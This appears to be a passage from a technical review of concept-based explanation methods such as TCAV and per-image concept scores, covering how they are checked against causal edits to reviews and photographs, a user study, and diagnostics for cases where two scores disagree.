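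The analyst should calculate the correlation between scores and effects separately for each concept. Suppose three concepts have average effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and a per-image score has the same three averages. Within each concept, three photographs have scores that differ from the average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and effects that differ from it by 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Pooling all nine pairs of scores and effects gives a correlation of 0.8, although the score ranks the photographs in reverse order of their effects for every concept.

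As with the averages, the CDS should do better than conceptual sensitivity alone. It should also be specific to the concept. If the score for "striped" predicts the effect of removing the grass as well as that of removing the stripes, it may only be identifying photographs on which the classifier's output changes easily.

### Individual effects in text

Researchers have built tests of this kind for language models. *CEBaB* starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended change for 99% of the edits.

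In *CEBaB*, the individual causal concept effect is the model's output for an edited review minus its output for the original. Averaging these differences over many reviews estimates the causal concept effect defined by Goyal and colleagues. For BERT, a language model trained here to predict star ratings, changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. *CEBaB* evaluates explanation methods on the individual effects, arguing that the most practical question is why a model gave its output for an actual input.

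TCAV gives one number per class, so the researchers adapted it by using the conceptual sensitivity of each review, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They compared it with random guesses and with a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review. These are the errors for BERT with five possible ratings, where lower is better:

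| What the error measures | Adapted TCAV | Random guess | Similar review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Size of the effect | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Direction and size together | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Adapted TCAV was no better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect and worse than chance at predicting its size. Its better result on the combined measure probably doesn't reflect skill, and its predictions may just have been close to zero. A method that predicted no effect on any review would have equal size and combined errors, and TCAV's are nearly equal.

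The test put TCAV at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers trained the CAV for "food" to separate reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. That direction represents "mentions food", and TCAV was not told whether an edit made the food better or worse. A CAV that contrasted good food with bad food might have done better. However, a method that erases the concept from the model's internal representation was not given any information about the edit either, and its direction error was 0.59.

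Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to longer texts in *LIBERTy*: medical self-reports, job applications and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. They defined a causal model of how the concepts influence one another and had GPT-4o turn each set of concept values into a text. To create an edited version, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same fictional author and template. They compared per-text explanations with individual effects, and global explanations with average effects.

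Order-faithfulness, a new measure, suits scores with no fixed scale. Suppose changing a job applicant's education affects their predicted rating more than changing their age does. An explanation is correct on this pair if it also gives education the larger effect. The best per-text method, which finds similar texts that already have the changed concept, was correct 74% of the time, averaged over five models and three data sets.

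Toker and colleagues tested TCAV's concept vectors only as part of a global method, ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among several concepts. In both published examples that include ConceptSHAP, it found only one of the three most important concepts. The study does not show how well a per-text score based on these vectors would do.

Order-faithfulness also differs from the test on 100 photographs because it compares concepts within one text. A method that gave every text the same concept scores could therefore still do well if the concepts usually have the same order of importance. A per-image score needs both tests if people will use it to find both the main concept in a photograph and the photographs that depend most on a concept.

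### Individual effects in images

Editing a photograph is harder than editing a review, because something has to fill the space the concept occupied. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to test whether removing a concept from the pixels changes a prediction in the same way as erasing it inside the network. It tries several replacements for the sea in photographs of ships. The network may give different outputs for a ship on sand and a ship on grass, so the effect of removing the sea depends partly on what replaces it.

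The analyst also has to check, without relying on the score under test, that the edit removed the concept. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* proposes measuring how far the class probability and the concept's importance fall after an edit. A positive correlation between the two drops would count as a sign that the removal succeeded. This is reasonable for evaluating generated images, which is the study's purpose, but it would be circular in a test of TCAV or the CDS because the score would help decide which edits count. Human judges or a separate image classifier could check the edits instead.

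*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* compares edits with TCAV on celebrity faces. One of its classifiers predicts whether the people who labelled the data would call a face attractive. The researchers took faces of young people that the classifier had rated unattractive, changed one feature with an image generator, and recorded how often the prediction flipped. They also calculated TCAV scores for moving towards or away from each concept:

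| Change | Women: TCAV | Women: flipped | Men: TCAV | Men: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.977 | 0.3% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 8.5% | 0.011 | 21.4% |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 57.4% | 0.714 | 14.7% |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 35.0% | 0.646 | 30.6% |

A concept can have a high TCAV score but cause few flips because it can push nearly every face in one direction without pushing many across the decision boundary. The disagreement about direction is a bigger problem, because TCAV finds that arched eyebrows favour "attractive" on almost every face, yet removing them flipped more predictions to "attractive" than adding them did. The study suggests that the CAV may also have captured features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. The edits have weaknesses too. For example, the generator can slightly change a person's apparent age, and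 the researchers checked its output only by eye.

The same study shows how an average can hide differences between subgroups. Giving people grey hair changed an age classifier's prediction from young to old in 31.8% of cases overall, but in 58.0% of cases for men and 18.1% for women. TCAV may miss such differences. In the table, its scores for removing a big nose are almost the same for women and men, but the edit flipped about four times as many predictions for women.

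These results are averages over individual edits. The study does not include a per-image score, but correlating one with the outcomes of the individual edits would take little extra work.

### One concept, many directions

A per-image score can also fail because the concept varies between images. CAVLI uses the same CAV for every photograph, which assumes that the network represents "striped" similarly in all of them. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) tested a similar assumption by computing a separate concept vector for each image.

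The method starts with an image in which someone has outlined the concept, such as a car. It finds one weight per grid of activations so that the weighted sum of the grids matches the outline as closely as possible. These weights form the vector for that image. The researchers then group similar vectors. They did this with six network architectures and three image collections.

The vectors for "car" split into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Some concepts overlapped, such as cars with buses and trucks, and bicycles with motorcycles. Some images were outliers within their concept. Mikriukov and colleagues found that training a single vector on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups.

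If "striped" splits up similarly, a CAV trained mostly on close-ups of fabric may give accurate scores for a zebra that fills the frame but inaccurate scores for a distant herd. The mean CDS could still match TCAV, because both would use the same CAV. The evidence is indirect, however, because each vector separates the concept from the background of its own image, so some of the variation comes from the backgrounds. The vectors also show how the network represents a car, not whether a prediction depends on it. An analyst could follow up by training separate CAVs for near and distant zebras, then checking whether the new scores predict the effects of edits better than the old ones did.

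Schrouff and colleagues use their own per-image score, ICS, to give an example of plausible variation between images. Across three photographs, as the camera moves closer to a zebra, the score for "striped" rises and the score for "horse" falls. They chose the photographs by hand, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it.

### Useful to people, but is it accurate?

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether ICS helps people. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether a particular network would label each of 40 images "zebra". All participants received basic facts about the network.

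| Explanations shown | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 |
| Class-level scores | 28 | 0.65 |
| Class-level and per-image scores | 23 | 0.82 |

Per-image scores clearly helped participants, but class-level scores alone did not. Participants who saw the per-image scores also agreed with one another more often about what the network would do. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have put class-level explanations at a disadvantage because it was about single images, many of them unusual.

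A score's usefulness for this task does not prove that it identifies the right concept. If the network gives "zebra" a probability near zero all along the path from the baseline to the image, ICS is near zero for every concept. A participant could therefore take a row of zeros to mean "not zebra" without looking at the concept names. One question showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for which every score was zero and the network did not predict "zebra". Some participants wondered whether they could trust zeros in this way.

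The benefit was also smallest on the images that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most valuable. On those 11 images, average accuracy was 0.68 without explanations and 0.74 with both kinds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Two extra groups would help separate these possibilities. One could see the right scores with the concept names swapped. If that group did just as well, the names would not matter. The other could see each image with a different image's scores, as in the shuffle at the start of this section. The class averages would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would come from losing the link between score and image. Even with these groups, the study would have tested ICS and not the CDS.

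### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The mean CDS and TCAV can disagree about a concept for several reasons, only some of which are faults in the CDS.

| Cause | How it creates a mismatch | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling signs | A few large scores outweigh many small ones of the opposite sign | Plot the individual scores, and compare their mean with the mean of their absolute values |
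| Subgroups | The concept matters for some images and not for others, and the two summaries weight these groups differently | Calculate both scores separately for each group, such as near and distant zebras |
| Noisy CAV | The concept direction changes with the example images | Retrain the CAV on new examples and see whether either score moves by as much as the gap |
| Reversal | The CDS ignores the concept's direction | Replace γ with \|γ\| and see whether the mismatch disappears |
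| TCAV error | TCAV responds to a concept that the network does not use, or to a related one | Edit the concept in the images and see which score matches the effects |
| Unstable masks | γ depends on which superpixels the random masks hide | Recalculate γ with new masks and more masked copies |

Replacing γ with |γ| and plotting the scores need no new computation, so these checks should come first. Editing images takes the most work, but it is the only check in the table that can show which of the two scores is wrong.

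The unexplained mismatch over "indoor" in GoogleNet would be a good first case to check. If both scores came from the same photographs and CAVs, a negative mean for |γ| × CS would suggest reversal, while a positive mean would suggest that a few photographs with large positive sensitivities had outweighed the rest.
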